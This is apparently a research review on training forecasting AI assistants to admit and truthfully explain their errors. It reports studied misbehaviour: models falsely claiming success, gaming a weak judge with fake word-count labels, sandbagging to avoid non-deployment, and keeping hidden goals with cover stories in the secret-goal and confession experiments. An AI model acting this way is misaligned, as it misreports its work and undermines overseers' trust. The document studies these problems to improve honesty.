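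The memory in this test held a record for each past week rather than written lessons. Each record included the ratio of actual sales to the original forecast, which was 1.025 in the first week and 1.181 in the second. The agent could raise its forecast for the third week because the original forecasts had been too low, without any explanation of why sales had been higher. The better result in the third week is therefore weak evidence for keeping a log of errors and no evidence for the one-sentence lessons.

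### Naming the question that will decide the outcome

A post-mortem may also end with what to watch next, for example that the bank's decision now depends on the next wage report. A developer can score such a claim without waiting for the bank's decision. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) does this by checking whether a prediction market moves when the awaited information arrives. The models it tested were looking ahead rather than explaining misses, but the method would work for both.

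They gave eight models 293 questions from Polymarket with up to ten news articles each. For each one, a model had to name a yes-or-no question that would have an answer within a set 30-day window and that would change the odds. The researchers then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before the answer arrived with its average in the 24 hours after. If the probability moved from p to p′, the score in bits is

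p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

A move from 50% to 60% scores 0.029 bits. A question that never gets a clear answer scores zero, so vague questions don't pay.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, about what a move from 50% to 57% would score. Choosing a moment at random still averaged 0.007 bits, like a move from 50% to 55%, because market prices are always moving. Picking the largest move in each window with hindsight would have averaged 0.129 bits. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing.

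The score can depend on small details of wording. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question about whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote one about whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The market moved when the police arrested two suspects, so the first question scored 0.135 bits. Charges followed four days later, when the market price already reflected most of the news, and the second question scored 0.002 bits. Both models had identified the same development, but their scores differ by a factor of almost 70.

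Good scores tend to go with useful questions. When Dai and colleagues told three other models the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's questions, those models' average Brier score on the original questions improved from 0.198 to 0.176. But Dai and colleagues acknowledge that other news may move the price at the same time. An assistant could exploit this by naming questions that will be answered on busy news days, when the market is likely to move anyway.

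A high score also doesn't show that the named question influenced the assistant's own forecast. Reber and colleagues contrast CruxBench with their test, which checks whether a model's forecasts disagree on the questions it names. If the assistant copied the market odds in June, it could still point to the wage report afterwards and earn a good score when the market reacted. The wage report would matter to the bank's decision but would not explain the 80% forecast.

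### When a false account teaches a useful lesson

Suppose the assistant blames its June miss on the jump in the oil price, resolves to leave more room for shocks, and starts saying 70% where it used to say 80%. If it was overconfident, as in the earlier calculation, its Brier score improves by 0.02 per question. But the oil price rose two weeks after the forecast, so the rise can't have been the reason the assistant said 80%. A developer who looks only at later forecasts will reward the wrong explanation along with the good lesson.

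The same confusion could arise with the minutes. "Read the minutes before forecasting a rate decision" is good advice for almost any forecaster, and it would remain good advice even if a rerun showed that this assistant ignores minutes when it has market odds to copy. In that case, the assistant's statement that its forecast was wrong because it hadn't read the minutes would be false, and the advice would help only once the assistant also stopped copying the odds.

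A true account may also do nothing to improve later forecasts. If a bug kept the assistant from seeing recent news and the developer has since fixed it, correctly identifying the bug as the cause won't make the assistant more accurate. The account would still be worth having, because users would learn from it that the cause of the miss no longer applies.

To test whether later forecasts depend on the truth of an account, a developer can give one copy of the assistant a lesson with the true explanation of its error, and another copy the same lesson with a false but plausible explanation. If both copies improve equally, the developer can't tell from later forecasts which explanation is true, and needs reruns to decide.

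## Can training make a model admit that it failed?

A developer who can score an assistant's explanations of its errors can also use those scores as a reward to train it to write better explanations. Admitting that an attempt failed should be the easiest part to train, but the usual methods for training forecasters don't reward even that.

### What forecasting models get rewarded for

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model on 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, then on a larger set that added 100,000 machine-written questions. The reward was the negative of the Brier score, so the 80% forecast of a June rate cut would earn −0.64. Each training attempt ends when the model gives its probability. It never writes a post-mortem, so whether it would blame the inflation figure or itself has no effect on the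 reward.

Turtel and colleagues did make explanations a small part of the reward. Training on the larger set could make the model produce gibberish, so they deducted points when it gave no explanation for its forecast and could add points for a good one. But the model wrote these explanations before the outcome, to argue for its forecast. Rewarding their quality may make them read better without making them more accurate about what led to the forecast.

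Newer systems use the same kind of reward but give the model more to do. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model run its own web searches during training and submit a probability with a written rationale, but the reward depended only on the probability. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains a model on live questions and rewards it once they resolve.

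Such a reward still affects the reasoning indirectly. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), the model makes four attempts at each question. Once the question resolves, training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely, including their reasoning. Suppose one attempt at the central bank question misreads the governor's speech as a warning against a cut and puts the chance of a cut at 40%, while another reads it correctly and says 80%. The bank doesn't cut in June, so training reinforces the misreading. Such accidents should partly cancel out over thousands of questions, but Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding a single outcome can produce reasoning that merely rationalizes outcomes.

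Some developers also reward a model for accurately stating how likely it is to be wrong. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave a model one point for a right answer, minus the squared difference between its stated confidence and the result. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and one given with 10% confidence earns −0.01. They trained the model on factual questions, many of which had some or all of the relevant paragraphs removed. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 when they rewarded only right answers, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% compared with 63.0%). This training would make a forecaster more honest about its doubts in advance, but it wouldn't teach the forecaster to explain an error afterwards.

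Changing the reward can also make a model admit ignorance less often. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. With a Brier-type reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Under that reward, a guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, earned on average only 0.01 more than "Unknown". When the researchers added a point for each right answer, the advantage of guessing rose to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The change was sensible, since the model became more accurate and its Brier score was no worse.

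Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, reward a model for how well it researches a question instead of for whether its forecast was right. A judge model that doesn't know the outcome scores the searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and record-keeping at each stage of the research. A fabricated fact gets the lowest possible reward. One of the two models they trained had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions, compared with 0.205 for GPT-5.5 in a simpler setup.

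Chai and colleagues chose this reward partly because they had checked 150 forecasts on 30 questions by hand and found that those with an error in the research or reasoning turned out right about as often as those without one. Thirty questions are too few to rule out a moderate difference, but the result suggests that the outcome alone reveals little about whether the work was sound. A reward for sound work is closer to what a post-mortem needs than a Brier score is. But neither assesses how the model explains its forecast after the outcome is known, and a judge can only mark the reasoning that the model wrote down.

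### Twenty runs of one recipe

Outcome-only training doesn't reward a model for admitting failure, but the model may have made such admissions before the training began. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the admissions would continue through such training. Their main task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must use each of four numbers exactly once to reach a target. They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 examples, of which 135 ended with an admission that the search had failed. They then trained it by reinforcement learning for 300 steps, rewarding only correct solutions. They repeated this second stage 20 times, changing only the order of the puzzles and the randomness in the model's answers.

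The 20 resulting models solved between 34.0% and 49.0% of the test puzzles, but they admitted between 25.7% and 90.3% of their failures. Each admission rate comes from a few hundred failed attempts, so chance in the testing accounts for only a few points of that range. The starting model had admitted 67.7% of its failures. Ten of the 20 models admitted more than that and ten admitted less, so the training didn't consistently teach them to hide failures, but left the behaviour largely to chance. A developer who trained one model and checked only its solve rate wouldn't know whether it had become more or less likely to admit failure.

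Models that didn't admit a failure either stopped without comment or claimed success. One correctly wrote that 18 − 5 − 3 equals the target of 10, wrote that it had the answer, and then submitted an expression equal to 15. False claims of success followed 9% to 28% of failures, depending on the run.

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models, another task (finding the shortest path through a grid) and another training algorithm, PPO.

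| Setting | Runs | Failures admitted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen 1.5B | 20 | 26–90% | 34–49% |
| Arithmetic, OLMo 1B | 20 | 7–90% | 38–49% |
| Shortest path, Qwen 1.5B | 20 | 0–99% | 46–61% |
| Arithmetic, Qwen 7B | 19 | 0–77% | 15–56% |
| Arithmetic, Qwen 32B, told in the prompt to report failures | 8 | 6–63% | 30–62% |
| Arithmetic, Qwen 1.5B, trained with PPO | 8 | 67–81% | 23–26% |

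The 7B and 32B models also varied a lot in how many puzzles they solved, so their results are weaker evidence that admissions vary more than ability does. Gemma and Phi models didn't show the same large spread in tests of three runs each. Outcome-only training therefore won't necessarily cause this instability, but developers should check for it.

The main measure searched each response for phrases such as "unable to find", so it can miss admissions that are worded differently. In one longer run, that measure fell to 6.7%, while broader measures still found admissions in at least 88% of failures. But some models really did admit failure less often. Three of the 1.5B models trained for twice as long had almost stopped by the main measure, and even the broadest measure found admissions in only 10% to 22% of cases.

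### How a rounding error changes what a model admits

Training runs normally differ in many random choices at once. Feng and colleagues also ran a version in which they fixed all of those choices and changed only how the computer grouped its calculations. Each training step uses 32 of the model's attempts, which the computer can process in batches of 1 to 32 before adding up the results. The total would be the same in exact arithmetic, but computers round after each operation, so the grouping changes the last digits.

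Across six groupings, the admission rate ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%, while the solve rate stayed between 32.7% and 46.3%. When the researchers repeated a run with the same grouping, the results were bit-for-bit identical. The rounding has such a large effect because the model learns from its own attempts. A tiny change in one update slightly changes the model's next attempts, which then shape the next update, and the differences grow. With one run per grouping, there is no reason to think that any of the groupings makes models more candid.

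The divergence can also begin in the second half of training. Ten runs continued from the same checkpoint, saved halfway through training, and differed only in later randomness. Their final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%. This was the widest range in eight such tests, and most of the others were much narrower.

To admit a failure, a model has to check its answer, reach a point where it could report the failure, begin the report and finish it. In the arithmetic task, the models nearly always reached the point where they could begin a report, but what they wrote next varied widely. To find out why, the researchers stopped failed attempts at that point and had the models continue. In the main set of runs, the models admitted 71% of failures when they were not stopped and 76% when they were stopped and resumed with nothing added. The rate rose to 83% when the researchers inserted the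 blank line that had come before admissions in the models' training examples.

Adding a message that the answer was wrong made no reliable further difference, but supplying the first two words of an admission raised the admission rate by an average of 14 points more than the blank line alone. The experiment doesn't show whether a model that didn't admit its error had failed to detect it or had detected it without reporting it. The blank line matters only because of the format these models had learned.

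A user who asks an assistant for a post-mortem has already started the report. Assistants may therefore admit errors more consistently after a question resolves than the models in these experiments did unprompted, though the 32B models still varied widely despite instructions to report failures.

Training also works more reliably when a clear rule determines when the model should do something. The researchers taught models to write "Thanks for the question" at the start of half of their responses, with no rule for when. After reinforcement learning, some models never used the phrase and others used it 90% of the time. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly. The rule "State the forecast and the outcome after every resolution" also has a clear trigger.

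### A penalty for drifting

Feng and colleagues reduced the instability by penalizing the model for drifting from its starting point. They kept a frozen copy of the model from before the reinforcement learning. Whenever an attempt failed but had the right format, they compared the probability that the current model gave each word, or part of a word, with the probability from the frozen copy. If r is the natural logarithm of the copy's probability divided by the current model's, the penalty is proportional to

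e^r − r − 1.

This is zero when the two agree, 0.31 when the current model has halved the copy's probability and 0.19 when it has doubled it.

For the 1.5B model on arithmetic, the penalty reduced the standard deviation of the admission rate across runs from 18.9 percentage points to 8.9, but it also lowered the solve rate by 6 points. Slower learning explains part of the reduced variation, because unpenalized models with a similar solve rate had a standard deviation of 13.9 points. On shortest paths, the penalty lowered the solve rate by 8 points. With the penalty, the 7B models' standard deviation fell from 28 points to 9, their average admission rate rose from 32% to 80%, and their solve rate rose by 7 points. The 7B result comes from one task and one model, so it doesn't show that the penalty stops lowering solve rates as models grow.

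The researchers found no clear benefit from penalizing drift only around the point where a report could begin, although protecting just the sentence that contains the admission would have smaller drawbacks. Penalizing drift throughout the failed reasoning worked about as well as the full penalty and had similar drawbacks.

A forecaster would need a different version of the penalty, because a single forecast has no clear pass or fail. The 80% forecast missed, but 80% may have been the right probability. A developer could apply the penalty to every attempt. In the arithmetic task, this worked about as well, though the small model lost 8 points instead of 6. The penalty also only preserves what the starting model does, so a model that already blames the statistics office for its errors will keep doing so.

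### Confessions

Rewarding a model for admitting failure can strengthen that behaviour only if the model still shows it. In coding tasks, Feng and colleagues found that a reward for honest reports of failed tests couldn't restore the reports once the model had stopped producing them. A method from OpenAI avoids this problem by asking the model for a report every time.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method. After answering, the model receives another message requesting a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, states whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate judge model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it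 earned by cheating and can earn a second one for admitting it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and gave it tests designed to make it cheat, break instructions or make up facts. On average, it broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this as a share of all responses, so the share of bad responses that the model didn't confess must be higher. If the model had misbehaved in half of its responses, for example, that share would be 8.8%.

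The judge doesn't need to know whether the model really broke a rule, but it can make mistakes, so a model might learn to deceive it in the confession as well. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty will usually get more reward. In their example, an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a cheat has a 50% chance, so cheating gets more reward. If the model then denies cheating in its confession, it might again fool the judge half of the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and the judge can easily check a specific fault once the model has pointed it out. An honest confession gets more reward than a denial as long as it convinces the judge more than half of the time.

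OpenAI tested this argument by training with a deliberately weak judge. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of these failures in the main answers. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, until the model was confessing to nearly all of its failures. This is good evidence for the argument when a fault is easy to demonstrate, such as a wrong word count.

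Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a later, improved training run. The confessions hardly changed when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, the trained model was much more likely to name the bad behaviour and count it as a failure to meet a goal, instead of writing that it was unsure.

The exception was a test in which the model was told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. Confessions on this test seemed to get worse with training. But when the researchers read them, most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit.

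### Practising on small errors

The confession method trains a model on the kind of report the developer wants. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used much simpler examples and tested how far the training generalized. They wrote 385 high-school-level factual questions and made two short conversations from each. In one, the model answers correctly and, when asked, confirms that its answer was true. In the other, it gives a false answer and then admits that it was false. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations.

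They then gave the model long tasks with a secret goal. In one, a user asked it to book flights for conference visitors, while hidden instructions required it to book only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more, and to keep this confidential. Afterwards the researchers questioned the model about its goals. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret goal, while the fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it and rarely confessed to one it didn't have. On a measure that combines missed and false confessions, where 1 is perfect, the fine-tuned model scored 0.98 and the original scored 0. The questioning also brought out between 28% and 100% of the details of the secret goal, depending on the task.

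In a harder version, the researchers gave the model a cover story to use if it came under suspicion. Like the revised inflation figure, the cover story was a harmless explanation that the model could offer instead of the real one. In three of the four tasks, the fine-tuned model revealed as much as before, and it used the cover story in only 10% to 32% of interrogations.

But these secret goals were written in the model's instructions, so it only had to repeat what it could read. A forecaster that gave the market odds too much weight has no such text to repeat. The training also made the model less likely to follow the developer's instructions when they conflicted with the user's. It followed them 61% of the time, down from 72%. That may have made it more willing to disclose a confidential goal, though Li and colleagues doubt that this was the main reason.

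The researchers also tested what made the training carry over to other tasks. It carried over much less well when the model learned only to admit false answers that someone else had put into the conversation, without learning to produce them itself. The carryover also depended on what the model believed. In one version, they chose very hard questions that the model always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer, which suggests that it believed that answer. When they trained it to call those answers false, which was correct, most of the new honesty on other tasks disappeared. Much of it returned when they instead trained the model to call the answers true, which was wrong but matched its belief.

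### Would this work on a missed forecast?

After a question resolves, it is easy to get a model to admit that its forecast missed, because the miss is already on record. Confession training would probably bring the admission rate close to 100%, but the user would learn nothing new. The user doesn't know why the forecast missed, and there is little evidence that these methods reveal causes. Barak and colleagues tested whether confessions could help a monitor detect that a hint had influenced a model's answer, which is similar to detecting whether the market odds influenced a forecast. Confessions helped in some cases, but in many others a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the model's written reasoning.

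Most missed forecasts also involve no deliberate cheating, which is the behaviour that confessions catch best. OpenAI found that almost all failures to confess came when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realized its mistake. An assistant that overlooked the minutes of the bank's last meeting didn't realize its mistake either, and on 1 June it presumably would have confirmed that 80% was its honest estimate. If the forecast was sound and the outcome was bad luck, the assistant has nothing to confess, and a model that has learned to find a fault in every answer may invent one.

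The results on belief suggest a further risk. Suppose tests show that the assistant gave too much weight to the market odds, and a developer trains it to say so. If the assistant has no evidence for that statement, the case resembles the hard questions on which the model had to contradict its own belief. The assistant may learn to recite the approved explanation without becoming more honest elsewhere. Nobody has tested this on forecasts, but the risk is a reason to show the assistant the evidence for a cause before training it to name that cause.

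The argument that honesty pays better depends on the judge, too. In an invented case, a judge accepts the inflation excuse 60% of the time, because the revision is real and the source is official. It accepts "I mostly copied the market odds" only 40% of the time, because the saved log contains no proof. The excuse then earns more, even if it is false. In the word-count task, the honest account was the easier one to verify. For a missed forecast it may be the harder one, unless the developer has run tests that can confirm it. (Training on such tests is a separate matter.)

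Confessions look more useful on the day of the forecast, before anyone knows the outcome. The assistant can then report things it has good grounds to know, such as a page that didn't load, a search it gave up on, or market odds it used after being told not to. These reports matter because a forecast can score well even when the research behind it went badly, as in an example run from Afifi and colleagues. The agent had to forecast whether President Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. By its fifth turn, a filter had blocked both pages it tried to open, and its evidence was mostly about Trump's first term and the 2024 campaign. It later answered 20%. No meeting took place, so the Brier score was an excellent 0.04.

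The agent's reasoning mentioned the blocked pages, but the reward used in training would have given the forecast the same 0.96 without that mention. Nobody would have asked for a post-mortem, because the forecast succeeded. A confession written on the day of the forecast could report the problem whatever the outcome.

Before paying for any training, developers could instruct the assistant to list every failed search and unread page beside its probability. They can check that list against the tool's log, so it is one of the few parts of the assistant's account that are easy to verify.

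A developer who does train on post-mortems also has to protect the forecasts, because the two have separate rewards but change the same model. Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once, because repeating questions with known outcomes taught it the answers instead of how to forecast. Post-mortems also contain outcomes, so a model trained on a post-mortem of the June miss learns that the bank waited until July. Its Brier score on other questions about that summer may then improve without the model forecasting any better. A fair test therefore has to use questions that resolve after the last post-mortem in its training.

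## Can training make a model name the real cause of its error?

A developer who wants to reward a model for naming the true cause of its error must first find that cause without relying on the model's word. A judge can't check "I mostly copied the market odds" the way it checks a confession about sentence length, by counting words. Counterfactual reruns can identify the cause, and three research groups have used them to train models. Those models answered trivia, exam and reasoning questions rather than forecasting questions, and most of the influences were short hints.

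### CREDIT, step by step

Zhou and colleagues, who score a model's account of its answer against reruns, also built a training method called CREDIT on the same idea. It has four steps:

1. The model receives a question and a piece of outside information that points to an answer, such as a user's suggestion. It reasons, answers, and ends with a line that names any information it relied on or says "none".
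2. The researchers withhold the information and ask the question four more times. As in their scoring, the information counts as influential if the model had given the suggested answer but now repeats it at most once.
3. They rewrite only the closing line to match the result. For influential information, the new line names the source and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise it says "none". The reasoning and the answer stay as the model wrote them, right or wrong.
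4. They fine-tune the model on the edited responses, keeping every influential case and at most two of the others for each.

No person labels the training data. The small model Qwen3-8B learned from about 27,500 edited responses, in which the information came from a user, a retrieved passage, a search tool or another AI.

Before training, Qwen3-8B never credited a user's suggestion that had changed its answer. Its balanced accuracy was 0.49, and guessing would get 0.5. After training, it failed to credit 14% of the suggestions that had changed its answer and falsely credited 14% of those that hadn't, raising its balanced accuracy to 0.86. Two more training runs gave 0.87 and 0.90, and three other models of 7 to 14 billion parameters ended between 0.85 and 0.90. When the researchers shuffled the closing lines among the examples before training, the score stayed at 0.50, so the model must have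 learned from the rerun labels and not just from practice writing such lines.

The training made the influence of suggestions in the prompt visible but did not reduce it. When the prompt contained a wrong suggestion, Qwen3-8B answered correctly 57% of the time after training, about the same as the 59% before. A forecaster trained this way might keep copying the market odds, but its explanations would disclose this.

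Eleven leading models given the same instruction but no such training scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on a larger set of 1,708 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged the influence of 10% of the suggestions that had changed its answer, and GPT-6.1 Sol acknowledged 17%. The trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.79 on this set, so its lead is smaller than the 0.86 implies, but still clear. Suggestions changed its answer about 900 times, compared with 126 to 396 times for the leading models, so it also had more to disclose.

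Clearer instructions didn't close the gap. When Zhou and colleagues stated the test in the prompt, telling the model to name only information whose absence would have changed its answer, the untrained Qwen3-8B reached only 0.56, and two other small models didn't improve.

Training the model's reasoning doesn't fix its closing line either. In one comparison, the researchers edited the reasoning in the training examples, adding a sentence to acknowledge each influential suggestion. After training, the model's reasoning scored 0.74, but its closing line scored 0.50. The examples often ended with "none", which could have taught the model to do the same, but leaving the closing line out of the training made no difference. A developer who wants truthful post-mortems should therefore train the post-mortem itself.

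### Causes that the training left out

Results for other kinds of information depended on what the training covered. The table shows Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy.

| Source of the information | Untrained | Trained on users' suggestions only | Trained on all four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Search tool | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
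| Tag attached to the question (never in training) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| User who claims expertise (never in training) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Note in the developer's instructions (never in training) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Training on suggestions alone taught the model to name either the user's suggestion or no cause at all. In a separate check, it wrote "none" in 63 of 75 cases where a search result had changed its answer. A forecasting model trained only on errors caused by bad data might similarly learn to name either bad data or no cause.

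Training on four sources helped with two of the three unseen sources but not with the third, notes in the developer's instructions. When such a note simply stated an answer, the trained model almost always gave that answer, even if it was wrong, and credited the note in only 2% of the cases where the note influenced it. A forecasting assistant also works under developer instructions, which might tell it to stay close to the market.

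The test most similar to using news articles gave the model passages written to argue for a wrong answer. The untrained model credited the passage in 98% of the cases where it affected the answer and 65% of those where it didn't. After training, the first rate fell to between 86% and 92% and the second to between 21% and 38%, depending on the run. When a prompt contained two conflicting sources, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.64 to 0.75, and a forecast may draw on a dozen sources.

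### Self-knowledge or a learned rule?

The remaining mistakes suggest that the trained model tends to credit information that matches its answer, even when the answer doesn't depend on it. In one example, a user asked how many houses there are in a game of Monopoly and suggested 32. The model answered 32 and attributed its answer to the suggestion, although it had also answered 32 in all four reruns without it. Of 50 false attributions that annotators examined, 48 followed this pattern. Such mistakes were also more common when the model was less confident in its answer. When the answer matched the information but didn't depend on it, the model falsely credited the information 16% of the time if all four reruns had produced that answer, and 40% if only three had.

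This looks like a rule of thumb such as "if the question is hard and my answer matches the suggestion, credit the suggestion". Zhou and colleagues tested how well an outside observer could identify influenced answers with such a rule. Among answers that matched the suggestion, a classifier that saw only the question and the suggestion ranked an influenced answer above an uninfluenced one 78% of the time. Adding the model's closing line raised this to 87%. A classifier that saw the question and the suggestion, and also knew whether the suggestion was correct, reached 91%. Adding the closing line to that classifier raised its score by only three percentage points.

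Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from a learned rule that an outsider could also apply. Some of it may depend on information about the model itself, because asking the untrained model whether it knew the answer predicted influence less well than the trained model's closing lines did. Zhou and colleagues claim that the reports of influence are accurate, not that the model introspects.

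The three-point figure may be more relevant to post-mortems, because their writers already know how the question resolved, just as the better-informed classifier knew which suggestions were correct. A learned rule that is usually right can still be useful to a treasurer, but it may fail without warning on a kind of error that the training didn't include.

Training the closing line separately from the reasoning can also make the two contradict each other. One question asked which leader Ramón Mercader had assassinated, and included a tag naming Fidel Castro as the verified answer. Without the tag, the model always answered Leon Trotsky. With it, the model answered Castro and named the tag as its source in its reasoning, but wrote "none" in its closing line. Among responses whose reasoning included a draft of the closing line, the share in which the final version contradicted the draft rose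 from 2% to 26% after training.

### Other ways to train for true causes

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) reward explanations directly in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They insert a word or an opinion into a question and check whether the model's decision changes. In one illustration, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model decides the motive is to be helpful. If Jordan "secretly" stays late, the model might decide the motive is to take credit. A faithful explanation would then mention the secrecy. The model earns one point if it mentions an inserted word that changed its decision or omits one that didn't, and no points otherwise.

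The researchers first trained two 8-billion-parameter models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The correlation between their answers and the truth rose from about 0 to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen3. But when these models had to explain a decision in their own words, they often said the word had made no difference. Rewarding the explanations worked better. The correlation between a word's influence on the decision and whether the explanation mentioned it was 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. This training on inserted words also helped Llama slightly when the influence was a user's opinion (a correlation of 0.18), but it didn't help Qwen.

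Cheah and colleagues recorded only once, before training, which words had changed a decision. A model's decisions can shift during training, so some of the measured improvement may come from decisions that shifted to match that record.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) test an explanation by whether it helps predict the model's behaviour. They add a hint to a question, for example that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. A second model reads the first model's reasoning and predicts what it would have answered without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state how the hint affected its answer, and trains on the new version.

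On logic problems, this raised the share of influential hints that the second model caught from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and said they thought it wasn't. Before training, the model's reasoning mentioned the user's opinion but gave other reasons for agreeing with it. After training, the model wrote in its reasoning that the act was inconsiderate, then that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective".

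The method improved predictions by only about two percentage points for general changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least". On two of four sets of questions, the second model's predictions also improved when it couldn't see the reasoning, so the answers had become more predictable but the reasoning hadn't become more informative. Hase and Potts also found little benefit for hints against an answer. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines missed hints and false alarms, the score rose from 53 to 57 for these hints, compared with 34 to 72 for hints in favour of an answer. In the central bank example, the most important cause was the minutes, which were evidence against a June cut, so this method might work worst on that cause.

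Training a model to give better answers does not necessarily make its explanations more truthful. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on explanations built to fit its own predictions usually made its explanations more faithful. Fine-tuning on the correct answers often improved faithfulness by less than 0.01 or reduced it. Training forecasters only on outcomes is likewise a poor way to get truthful explanations of their errors.

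Another proposal is to train a model to report what a probe detects in its activations. This would require fewer reruns, but the probes that Sarfati and colleagues trained estimate whether an answer is right. A model trained to report those estimates might state its confidence more accurately, but it still couldn't name the article that moved its forecast. A probe for causes would need training examples labelled with causes, and those labels would have to come from reruns.

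### What forecasting systems do with their misses

No published study appears to have trained a forecasting model on post-mortems of its own misses and rewarded it for naming the right cause. Several systems come close, including the forecaster in *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which ranked first on the FutureX benchmark for three weeks in a row. Its training uses resolved outcomes and successful runs, and rewards better forecasts rather than accurate explanations of bad ones. The system also keeps written lessons in a library outside the model, and lessons from 262 runs improved its Brier score from 0.135 to 0.122.

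The same system tests its diagnoses indirectly. It looks for weaknesses in its failed forecasts and writes new questions aimed at them. Accuracy fell from 60% on ordinary questions to 53% on the new ones, as expected if the diagnoses were right. But many of the new questions are harder for any forecaster, such as one that asks for a weightlifting champion's total in kilograms instead of the champion's name.

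Other systems record suspected causes without testing them. One agent in *FinEvolveBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial forecasting, writes possible reasons for its errors after the market results are known, and reads those notes before its next forecast in the same industry. Chang and colleagues tell their model to keep only signals that recur across several events. This rule guards against lessons drawn from one unlucky result, but it would discard a real cause that occurred only once.

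*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) applies a similar idea to problem solving. The model sees its failed attempt and the correct answer, and writes notes on its mistakes for use in training. The instructions allow that the reasoning may have been sound if the attempt ran out of space, but not if it ended in a wrong answer. A forecasting model would need to be able to answer that it made no mistake.

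### A proposed procedure

The methods above could fit together into a way of training forecasters to explain their misses. This is a proposal, and nobody has tested the whole of it:

1. When the assistant makes a forecast, save everything it read, its settings, and its probabilities for several dates.
2. After resolution, rerun the forecast unchanged, then with one possible cause changed at a time.
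3. Label each possible cause with the number of points by which it moved the forecast, and mark effects too small to distinguish from noise.
4. Train the assistant's post-mortems on these labels, using a reward separate from the one for its forecasts.
5. Test the trained assistant on kinds of error that were not in its training.

For the central bank question, the developer would save the assistant's search results on 1 June, along with its forecast of an 80% chance of a cut by 30 June and, say, an 88% chance of one by 31 July. Chai and colleagues' forecasting agent periodically records its probabilities, its evidence, the searches it has made and those it still plans to make. With such a record, the developer could see whether the assistant had planned to search for the minutes of the bank's last meeting.

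After the question resolves No, someone who doesn't know the outcome lists possible causes, using the log and a search limited to material from before 1 June. *Hindcast* (2026) describes a tool for this kind of search that uses an archive of Reddit posts frozen on the forecast date. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) describes another that replays past events as fixed sequences of what was known at each stage. The list for the June forecast contains the inflation figure, the market odds and the overlooked minutes.

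The developer then runs the assistant ten times unchanged and ten times to test each possible cause, for 40 runs in total. The unchanged forecast averages 80%. Removing the inflation figure lowers the average to 75%. Removing the market odds lowers it to 73%, if the assistant then starts from 50% instead of the market's 60%. Adding the minutes lowers it to 50%. Each difference has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so even the five-point drop from removing the inflation figure is probably real. The developer doesn't need to rerun the forecast to rule out the oil price, because it rose after the forecast was made. The timing excuse also fails, because the saved probabilities imply only a 40% chance of a cut in July after no cut in June.

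As in CREDIT, the developer keeps the assistant's admission of the miss and rewrites only the part about causes. The new version could read: "The minutes, which I did not find, would have lowered my forecast by about 30 points. The market odds added about 7 and the inflation figure about 5. Even with the minutes I would have said 50%, so the evidence did not settle the question."

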